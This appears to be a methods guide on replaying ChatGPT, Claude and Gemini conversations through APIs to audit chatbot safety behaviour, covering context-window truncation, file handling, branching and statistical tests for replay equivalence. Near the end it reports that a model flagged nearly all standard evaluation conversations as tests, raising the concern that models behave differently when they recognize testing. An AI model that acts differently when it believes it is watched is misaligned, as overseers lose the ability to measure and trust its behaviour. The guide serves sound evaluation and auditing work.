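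Because the app sends the earlier turns again with each new message, the input keeps growing. When it gets close to the context window, the app can do one of four things, or combine them:

| Method | What the model receives | Problem with replaying the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns | Recent turns, word for word | The API model gets early messages that the app's model did not |
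| Summarize older turns | A summary, then recent turns | The API model gets details and wording that the summary left out |
| Retrieve parts of older turns | Recent turns and earlier passages that seem relevant | The API model gets the passages that the app passed over |
| Refuse to continue | The whole conversation, until the chat ends | None from length |

The visible messages also share the window with other text. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Pricing*, this includes system instructions, tools, saved memories, reasoning and the reply, and the room for the user's input varies with the features in use. Anthropic likewise reserves part of Claude's window for the reply.

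### Context windows by plan

OpenAI publishes ChatGPT's context windows in its plan table. *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, a guide from AI Toolbox, which sells a ChatGPT browser extension, copied the figures for every plan on 9 September 2026. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* and the older *What is the maximum prompt length?*. The Gemini figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from Subchoice, a subscription comparison site.

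| App and plan | App window (tokens) | Date | Nearest API model and its window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | Instant 27K; reasoning varies | September 2026 | gpt-5.6-luna, 1,050,000 |
| ChatGPT Go | Instant 54K; reasoning 256K | September 2026 | gpt-5.6-luna, 1,050,000 |
| ChatGPT Plus and Business | Instant 54K; reasoning 256K | September 2026 | chat-latest, 400,000 (mid-2026) |
| ChatGPT Pro | Instant 128K; reasoning 400K | September 2026 | chat-latest, 400,000 (mid-2026); gpt-6-astra, 1,050,000, for the Pro option |
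| ChatGPT Enterprise | Instant 128K; reasoning 256K | September 2026 | chat-latest, 400,000 (mid-2026) |
| Claude, paid plans | 1M for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, and Haiku 5.5; 500K for Fable 5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6; 200K for others | Late 2026 | Same model name; 200K for most models and up to 1M for Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in November 2025 |
| Claude Free | Varies with demand | November 2025 | Same model name |
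| Gemini, Google AI Pro | Up to 1M | Spring 2026 | Depends on the model |

The ChatGPT figures may have changed when GPT-6 reached ordinary chat in October, and the earlier figures are uncertain too. OpenAI's plan table in June listed 27K for free users on Instant, but its mid-2026 help page for GPT-5.5 listed 16K. The help page also listed 32K for Plus and Business, while September's table listed 54K. Someone replaying a conversation from that summer should try both figures for the user's plan.

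The space available for the user's text may be much smaller than the full window. OpenAI estimates the maximum input at 320 pages for a 256K reasoning window and 680 pages for a 400K one. According to its help page, OpenAI reserves 128K tokens of each window for output, which leaves 128K and 272K for input. Both estimates therefore work out to 400 tokens per page. At that rate, the Free plan's 12 pages are about 4,800 tokens out of 27,000, and the 40 pages for Instant on Plus are about 16,000 out of 54,000.

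OpenAI does not say whether the chatbot's earlier replies count towards those pages. If they do, even a 20-turn conversation like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study could exceed the Free plan's allowance, because exchanges averaging 240 tokens would fill it.

### What happens when the window is full

**ChatGPT.** OpenAI says that ChatGPT "manages a shared context window" but doesn't explain how it shortens a conversation. According to AI Toolbox, the app usually stops sending the oldest messages without telling the user. *Context Length*, a guide from the London School of Economics, also warns that ChatGPT gives no alert.

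Sometimes ChatGPT ends the chat instead. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit* quote a notice that they have reached the maximum length and can continue in a new chat. The app may have been dropping early messages long before the notice appeared, so the notice doesn't prove that the model received the whole conversation.

**Claude.** The LSE guide says Claude's app stops a chat before it reaches the limit. Anthropic now says that Claude automatically manages long conversations for users who have code execution turned on, so the guide's description may apply only when code execution is off. An investigator should therefore ask whether the user had it on, even if the conversation didn't involve code.

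**Gemini.** According to a user's post on Google's developer forum (*Have You lost an open conversation/ eg. Code, story, study notes/?*), the oldest messages drop out when the context window is full. This is not an official statement from Google, so it is worth testing before relying on it.

**OpenAI's API.** A programmer can choose among three behaviours:

- By default, `truncation` is "disabled", and a request that is too long fails with an error.
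- With `truncation` set to "auto", the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits.
- With compaction, the programmer sets a token threshold. When the conversation crosses it, the server condenses the earlier history into an encrypted item that carries the important information forward.

The default is safest for a replay because the researcher can decide exactly what to remove. OpenAI says the compaction item is not meant for people to read, so nobody can check what it kept. If an app summarizes old turns, a summary that the researcher writes and publishes is a better substitute.

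The "auto" setting has also cut text that fit within the model's context window. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a forum thread about GPT-5.2, a developer measured a single message at 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto", although the window was 400,000 tokens. Splitting a similar amount of text into two messages of about 68,000 tokens each prevented the cut. The limit apparently applied to each message, so a replay containing a pasted book could have lost nearly half of it without an error.

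### How a cut can reverse a finding

Suppose that a conversation has reached 60,000 tokens in an app with a 32,000-token window. The app uses 3,000 tokens for instructions and keeps 4,000 free for the answer:

32,000 − 3,000 − 4,000 = 25,000 tokens left for the conversation

60,000 − 25,000 = 35,000 tokens left out

If the app drops the oldest turns of a 60,000-token conversation, its model receives only the last 25,000 tokens. An API model with a 400,000-token window accepts all 60,000 without an error, so the researcher gets no sign that the replay includes turns the app's model didn't receive.

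Now suppose that the user mentioned a diagnosis of bipolar disorder near the beginning and asked the chatbot to speak up if they seemed manic. Much later, they write that they have barely slept for a week and are about to put their savings into a new business. A researcher wants to know whether the chatbot becomes more or less cautious as the conversation continues, and measures how often its replies urge the user to slow down. (These figures are invented.)

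| Length of conversation | API replay, full history | App, last 25,000 tokens at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 70% | 70% |
| 60,000 tokens | 85% | 40% |

At 20,000 tokens, the whole conversation fits and the two results agree. At 60,000, the API model can connect the lack of sleep with the diagnosis, but the app's model doesn't receive the diagnosis. The replay therefore suggests that the chatbot becomes more cautious in long conversations, although app users see it become less cautious.

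The cut also changes the explanation for a bad reply. Someone reading the full transcript might conclude that the model ignored a diagnosis it knew about, when the cut had removed that diagnosis from the model's input. A larger context window or a good summary might fix that reply, but further safety training might do little.

A full replay can also make an app look worse than it is. If the first 35,000 tokens contain a delusion that the chatbot gradually encouraged, a model that receives the whole conversation through the API may continue the pattern. The app's model, which no longer receives that history, may respond more sensibly.

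### Pasted text and uploaded files

An app may turn a long paste into an attachment, as one did in Wang and colleagues' study. The user may still think of the pasted text as part of their message, but the model may receive it as a separate file or only in extracts. In either case, a researcher who copies the text into the user's message in the API is testing a different input.

Apps can also search an uploaded file and give the model only the passages that match the question. Suppose a user uploads a 200-page contract and asks whether they can cancel early. If the app retrieves the cancellation clause on page 20 but misses an exception on page 150, the answer will be wrong. A model that receives the whole contract through the API might answer correctly, and the researcher might mistakenly credit the model version or reasoning effort.

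Sending the original file through the API doesn't guarantee a match either. OpenAI's API has a `detail` setting for files, and on GPT-5.6 and later models its default selects high-quality rendering. The app may process the file differently.

If the user still has the file, the researcher can replay the question once with the whole file and once with only the passages that the app cited. If both versions give the same answer, how the app handled the file probably didn't matter. If the answers differ, the researcher should report both, because the citations may not list everything that the model received.

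### Edited and regenerated turns

Many apps let users edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply. Each change starts a new branch, and the screen normally shows one branch at a time. A screenshot can therefore make a conversation look continuous even if the user went back and changed it several times.

The replay should follow only the branch that led to the reply in question. If the app's data export contains every version, the researcher can trace back from that reply message by message. Sorting the export by time could mix messages from different branches.

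Regenerated replies also affect estimates of how common a behaviour is. If the chatbot agrees with a user's theory in 20% of its replies, a user who generates five versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one that agrees, and may continue the conversation from that version. A replay would correctly show agreement in 20% of replies, but the transcript alone would not show why this user got a reply that agreed. Asking the user how many versions they tried could help explain this.

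### Earlier reasoning and message labels

A transcript usually contains the model's replies but not the full hidden reasoning behind them. Whether this matters depends partly on the model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 models in the API use the available reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while earlier models use only reasoning from the current turn. ChatGPT may handle earlier reasoning differently.

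The model's reasoning in an early turn might include serious doubts about a user's claim, while its polite reply omits them. If the app keeps that reasoning, the doubts can influence later replies. A researcher working from the transcript can supply only the polite reply.

A researcher cannot recover the missing reasoning from the transcript, but can estimate whether it matters by generating a similar conversation through the API and running its last turn twice, first with `reasoning.context` set to `all_turns` and then to `current_turn`. In *Conversation state*, OpenAI tells programmers who manage the history themselves to send back every output item, including the encrypted reasoning, so the test needs those items as well as the visible text.

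Assistant messages in OpenAI's API can also carry a `phase` label, which marks them as intermediate commentary or a final answer. OpenAI warns that omitting it can degrade performance on GPT-5.3-Codex and later models. A researcher rebuilding a conversation by hand should label each completed reply `final_answer` and any progress update `commentary`.

### Keeping the original replies or generating new ones

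To replay a conversation of many turns, a researcher can keep the chatbot's original replies and have the API write only the next one. They can also have the API write every reply from the beginning, in response either to the original user's messages or to a simulated user. These three methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original user messages and original replies; the API writes one new reply | How likely a reply was at that point in the conversation | The app's earlier replies can pull the API model towards the same behaviour |
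| Original user messages; the API writes every reply | Whether the API model would have taken the conversation in the same direction | Later user messages may refer to things the API model never wrote |
| Simulated user; the API writes every reply | How the model tends to behave in conversations that start this way | The simulated user may behave differently from the real one |

In an invented example, a conversation ends with the chatbot advising someone to stop taking their medication. The API model gives the same advice in 30 of 100 runs when the chatbot's earlier replies are kept, and in 2 of 100 when it writes every reply itself. The advice is fairly likely once the conversation has reached that point, but the API model's own replies seldom lead there.

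When replaying a particular incident, it is usually better to start by keeping the original replies, because they are what the user read. But keeping them is a poor way to test whether two models behave alike over a whole conversation. If the transcript already contains fifteen replies that encourage a delusion, even a much safer model may encourage it in the next reply.

When the API generates every reply, the researcher should read the new conversations and stop each one where the user's next message no longer makes sense, such as "Thanks, I'll try the second one" after a reply that contains only one suggestion. The researcher should put conversations that stop early in their own category, because counting them as harmless would lower the apparent rate of harm.

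OpenAI's API lets programmers continue a stored conversation by giving the ID of the previous response, but it does not carry over the text in `instructions`. A researcher who puts the system message there only in the first request will run the rest of the conversation without it.

### Finding the cut

1. Count the tokens in each message with the model maker's tool. OpenAI has a web page for this and an API endpoint that counts the input of a complete request. The visible text gives only a minimum, because the app adds hidden text.
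2. Look up the window for the plan, model and date. Subtract an allowance for instructions and the reply, and use a range if either is unknown.
3. Replay the full conversation, then shortened versions that keep only the most recent turns. In the example above, these might contain the last 35,000, 25,000 and 15,000 tokens. Cut between messages, keep the system message in every version and leave automatic truncation and compaction off.
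4. If the app may summarize, add a version that replaces the early turns with a short summary.
5. Compare the replies. If all versions behave alike, the cut probably doesn't matter for this finding. If they differ, test the app directly.

For the direct test, the researcher starts a new chat on the same plan and model, with memory off, and plants checkable facts throughout. They might mention a different locker number every 5,000 tokens, with ordinary conversation in between, and at 60,000 tokens ask for all the numbers. If the app returns only those from 35,000 onward, the cut probably lies between 30,000 and 35,000. The researcher should send the filler as several short messages, because the app might turn one long paste into an attachment.

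The researcher should ask only once in each chat. When the chatbot repeats a number, that number also appears in the recent text, so a later question would no longer test whether the original message is still in the model's input.

A missing number could also mean that the model received it and failed to find it. Sending the same conversation through the API with its full history helps distinguish these explanations. If the API model finds the early numbers in all ten runs and the app finds them in none of ten, it is much more likely that the app cut the early messages than that its model overlooked the numbers.

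A correct answer doesn't prove that the model received the whole conversation, since a summary could include the numbers or a search could retrieve them. Asking for the exact wording of an unimportant early sentence is a stricter test, because a summary would probably lose it. The question should avoid distinctive words from that sentence, because they could help a search find it.

These tests show how the app works today, but it may have changed its window or its way of shortening the history since an older conversation took place. The transcript may then give better evidence. For example, the chatbot may ask for a name the user had already given, or break a rule it had followed for weeks. The position of the first such lapse gives a rough idea of which shortened version to try first.

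## Testing and reporting a replay

A replay is close enough if its differences from the app are too small to change the study's conclusion. To judge this, a researcher first needs to know how much the app's answers vary when nothing has changed, because ordinary variation can otherwise look like a failed replay.

### Comparing the app with itself

The researcher should send each prompt to the app at least twice, in new chats, before comparing it with the API. Suppose that the app answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time. Two runs are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², so:

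chance that two runs agree = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Two answers from the app would therefore differ in 18% of pairs. An answer from a perfect replay would differ from the app's just as often, so one differing answer is weak evidence that the replay is flawed.

Self-agreement also depends on the task. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran a small open model twice on 40 hard maths and programming problems at temperature 0.7. The two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

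Agreement between the app and the API can also be misleadingly high. If the app is right 90% of the time and the API is always right, they agree 90% of the time, which is more often than the app agrees with itself. A better measure is the shortfall, the average of the two self-agreement rates minus the agreement between the app and the API. For a single question, the shortfall equals the squared difference between the two probabilities of a right answer.

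| API's chance of being right (app: 90%) | App with app | API with API | App with API | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 100% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 1 |
| 70% | 82% | 58% | 66% | 4 |

### How many answers are enough

Suppose that the API's true score is 88.0% and the app's is 84.6%, a gap as large as the average one that Wang and colleagues found. The number of independent answers needed on each side is roughly:

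*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1303) / 0.034² ≈ 1,600

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a study of two identical systems would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The same formula gives these numbers for other pairs of rates:

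| Rates to tell apart | Independent answers per side |
|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

Asking both sides the same questions can greatly reduce the number needed. The app and the API tend to miss the same hard questions, so much of the variation cancels when the researcher compares them question by question. If their answers were independent, with accuracies of 88.0% and 84.6%, exactly one side would be right on about 24% of questions. Suppose instead that exactly one side is right on only 10% of questions, the API on 6.7% and the app on 3.3%. The calculation becomes 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.034²) / 0.034², or about 670 questions, each asked once on each side.

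Repeating the same questions is a poor way to reach 1,600, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. For *K* runs per question, with a correlation of *ρ* between runs, the equivalent number of independent answers is:

total answers / [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

For a system that is right 88% of the time and agrees with itself 95% of the time, *ρ* is about 0.76. Asking it 100 questions 16 times each gives 1,600 answers, but they estimate its average score only as precisely as 129 independent answers would.

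Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that when question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can make scores differ more from one question to the next.

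The same problem affects paraphrases of one question and replies within one conversation. The simplest remedy is to calculate one average per question or conversation and treat those averages as the data. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles such groups and calculates sample sizes.

If a researcher replays a single incident only to learn how often that fixed conversation leads to a dangerous reply, each run counts as a separate observation. The result applies only to that conversation. The runs should be spread over more than one day and more than one account, in case a temporary fault affects some of them.

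### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A small study can easily miss a real gap. With 50 independent answers per side, a researcher would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the difference between 88.0% and 84.6%, and would otherwise find "no significant difference". Smaller and less careful studies would be even more likely to get that result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the study. The replay passes at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one against each end.) These invented results use a margin of 5 points:

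| Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.6 to 7.6 | No | Not shown | Too few data |
| 1 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes | Close enough |
| 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Different, but close enough |
| 9 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | No | Replay failed |

The third row occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed. Four of them also showed a significant difference between the languages, but it was never larger than 4.8 points.

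The margin should depend on the decision that the result will inform. If a regulator would act on a 10-point rise in bad advice, a 5-point margin may be reasonable. But if a behaviour occurs in 1% of the app's replies, a replay that showed it in 5% would still pass with a 5-point margin. A ratio is better in that case, such as requiring the replay's rate to be between half and twice the app's rate.

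Narrower equivalence margins require more answers. If the app and the API replay were both truly right 88% of the time, showing equivalence within 5 percentage points with 80% power would take about 720 independent answers per side. Showing it within 3 points would take about 2,000 per side.

The researcher should also run the test on two batches of answers from the app. The difference should in theory be zero, so a large one suggests a fault in the scoring or data collection, or a change in the app. Kaplan ran this check on two sets of 220 responses from one unmodified model, which another model rated on a seven-point scale. The average ratings differed by 0.05 points, well within his margin of 0.3.

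### Comparing free text

Free text has no single right answer, so the researcher has to compare the whole range of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether two sources produce text in the same way. Adapted to a replay, it works like this:

1. Send the same prompts to the app and the API, about ten times each, and cut all replies to the same length.
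2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same character.
3. Add the average similarity within the app's replies to the average within the API's, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two. This should be near zero if the sources match. The shortfall in the first table uses the same idea, with "right" and "wrong" in place of text.
4. Shuffle the "app" and "API" labels among the replies to each prompt and recalculate, about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the difference is significant.

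Gao and colleagues tried the method on models with known changes, such as weights stored at lower precision or a watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the method had a median power of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial API endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different text from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1.

Those figures come from comparing tokens. An outsider testing an app usually has to compare characters instead, which is less sensitive to small changes but still detected nearly every swap of one model for another.

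A positive result shows that the text differs, but not why, so it doesn't prove that the model is different. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system message. Adding a system message that contained only a space made Gao and colleagues' test report a difference in three of the five models. Across three different system messages, the test reported a difference in 10 of 15 cases, even though the weights hadn't changed in any of them.

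Because an app has a hidden system message, the test will probably detect a difference between the app and almost any replay, given enough replies. The test is therefore more useful for ranking candidate settings by their distance from the app than for deciding whether the best one is good enough. Researchers can decide that with an equivalence test on the behaviour under study.

#### Cheaper and meaning-based tests

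In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check companies that resell access to models by asking for simple choices from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours, rather than long text. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so 50 answers to each of five prompts usually reveal when a reseller has substituted another model. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test reached the right conclusion more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. As with text comparison, a changed setting can trigger a false alarm.

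The method can also estimate how an app divides its answers between two models. Suppose one model picks the number 7 in 60% of runs, another in 20%, and the app in 50%. If the app uses only these two models, a quarter of its answers came from the second, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. But a router that considers the content of a message might divide real conversations very differently, and the app's system message could also change how often the models pick 7.

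Other tests compare the meaning of replies. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use similarity in meaning to estimate both the size of a change and its significance. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, which uses a similar comparison to test whether a service's system prompt matches a known text. Prompt Detective could help check a rebuilt system message, but only if the model and other settings already match. These measures can miss important differences, such as the one between "stop taking the tablets" and "don't stop taking the tablets", which share a subject and most of their words. A researcher studying medical advice should therefore classify each reply by the advice it gives.

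### How large a shift counts

Small samples from the same app can differ a lot by chance. In the example from the section on temperature, the app refused in 20% of replies, warned in 50% and complied in 30%. Two batches of 50 replies from that app would have an average total variation distance of about 11%. For 80% power, detecting the 5% distance between the app and the API at temperature 1 would take about 1,000 replies per side, while detecting the 25% distance at temperature 0.5 would take about 60.

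The same caution applies to the fixed prompts that a researcher repeats to check for a change in the model version. With 20 yes-or-no prompts, one or two may shift noticeably by chance, so each needs a stricter threshold than 5%, namely 0.25% (5% divided by 20). A prompt that got "yes" in all ten runs at the start would have to fall to two or fewer in ten at the end to meet that threshold. Three would narrowly miss it.

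If many answers shift slightly, a single test that combines all the prompts can detect smaller shifts than testing each prompt separately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to monitor models cheaply, using prompts for which the model is about equally likely to give either of two answers.

These checks are worth making even in a short study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

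### Changing one setting, then several

The researcher should start with a plain API request and change one setting at a time. This shows which settings matter, but it can miss effects that appear only when two settings change together. Suppose that the app includes a safety warning in 60% of its replies, and the API gives these results (all invented):

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
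| No system message | 35% | 40% |
| Rebuilt system message | 45% | 60% |

Raising the effort alone adds 5 points, and adding the system message alone adds 10. If the effects added up, using both would give 50%, well short of the app's rate. Using both actually gives 60%, perhaps because the model follows the system message more closely when it reasons for longer. Someone who tested each change only on its own would have wrongly concluded that these settings could not reproduce the app's rate.

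Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since three effort levels, three temperatures and two system messages already make 18 versions. A tester can run fewer versions by combining only the settings that had an effect when changed alone, plus any that are likely to interact, such as effort and the system message. As with rebuilt system messages, the equivalence test should use prompts that were not used to choose the winning version.

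A replay may match the app on one measure but not on another. When Wang and colleagues added a system message, the consistency of their API results came close to that of the apps, but the accuracy gap remained. Two systems can also have the same average score while getting different questions right.

Averages across several behaviours can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on harmful advice to change their behaviour. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though two had clearly shifted.

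Kaplan also found that a match at one reasoning setting can disappear at another. A model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful answered much like one trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the harmful training had a clear effect when reasoning was off. A replay test should therefore measure the behaviour the study will report, at the reasoning setting the study will use.

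### When no replay is close enough

If every version fails, the researcher can test the app directly, persuade the company to run the replay, or study the API as a separate system.

| Option | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test the app by hand | Uses the product as people receive it | Too slow for rare behaviours |
| Automate the app | Produces many more answers | Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection |
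| Ask the company to replay real conversations | Includes real users and more of the app's hidden layers | Outsiders cannot check the private data |
| Replay public conversations through the API | Realistic prompts, open to anyone | Older conversations and no hidden app layers |

#### Testing in the app

Copying the 560 ChatGPT replies in Kirgis and colleagues' study by hand would take 28 hours at three minutes per reply. Even if the replies were independent, a behaviour with a 0.5% chance of occurring in each reply would have a 6% chance of not appearing in any of the 560.

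For a reply late in a conversation, the app's regenerate button may save work by producing another reply to the same history. Comparing a few regenerated replies with replies in new chats is still worthwhile, because the app may handle them differently. In an old conversation, the button may also use a newer model than the one that produced the original reply.

Wang and colleagues have released their software for automating the apps. At their limit of 150 questions every three hours, collecting 1,600 answers would take about 32 hours. Asking all 28,659 questions in the full versions of their six general benchmarks once would take about 24 days.

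Anyone reusing the software should check the company's terms first and may need legal advice or permission. If the app blocks some requests, the researcher should report how many and which ones. An app might block the most sensitive prompts more often, which would make the remaining answers look safer.

#### Replays run by the company

A company can replay conversations with its own logs, models and system messages. In the OpenAI study from the first section, Williams and colleagues wrote down their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. They also tested the replay method by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. The model and conversations were the same, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the replay setup.

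If the setup had reproduced the live product perfectly, the largest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Outsiders can make a similar check by collecting new app conversations and replaying them within hours.

For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But across all 20 behaviours, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. The study excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with attachments, so its rates may not apply to those uses.

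Real conversations also have the advantage of rarely looking like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify test conversations, it flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of standard evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a replay could match the app on artificial prompts and still misrepresent how the app behaves in ordinary use.

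In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could replace private ones. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in ChatGPT. 95% of the predictions were off by less than a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but far too rough to show that a replay matches an app within a few points.

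Errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. An outsider might also do worse than these results suggest, because OpenAI ran the conversations through its full safety system, which a public API request may not include.

If a company agrees to run a replay, outside researchers can make it more credible by choosing the behaviours to test and the margin beforehand, and by asking the company to report the error when the current model replays its own conversations. The company can publish these figures without releasing anyone's messages.

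### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the API side of the study and see which parts of the app remain unknown:

1. **App:** product, plan, device, model label, and whether memory, personalization and tools were on. Give the date, time and time zone of each reply.
2. **API:** exact model name, endpoint and any intermediary. Publish a complete request, list the settings left at their defaults, and save the settings that the API returned.
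3. **System message:** full text, source, date and role, or a statement that the request had none.
4. **Conversation:** which turns the request included, where any cut fell, and whether the earlier replies were original or new.
5. **Sample:** number of prompts, runs per prompt, accounts and days. Count errors, blocked requests and excluded answers separately for each side.
6. **Scoring:** instructions to the graders, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which side a reply came from.
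7. **Variation:** how often the app agreed with itself, and the same for the API.
8. **Result:** the difference with its confidence interval, the margin, and when the researcher chose it. Say whether the calculation treated prompts, conversations or single replies as independent.
9. **Search:** every combination of settings tried, including those that failed, and how the researcher chose the final one.
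10. **Unknowns:** the hidden layers that could still explain a difference.

Here is an invented claim that goes beyond its evidence:

> ChatGPT encourages delusions in 12% of its replies. We tested it through the API, which showed no significant difference from the app.

The study behind it used 40 opening messages, each sent ten times to the app and ten times to the API. A version that fits the evidence would be:

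> On 12 and 13 November 2026, we sent 40 opening messages about unusual beliefs to OpenAI's chat-latest model through the API, with a circulated ChatGPT system prompt. Of the 400 replies, 12% encouraged a delusion, compared with 16% in new chats on ChatGPT Plus. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, treating each opening message as one unit, ran from 1 point lower in the app to 9 points higher. This extends past the 5-point margin we had chosen in advance, so we cannot say that the API matched the app. We do not know whether both used the same model version, and these rates may not apply to longer conversations or other messages.
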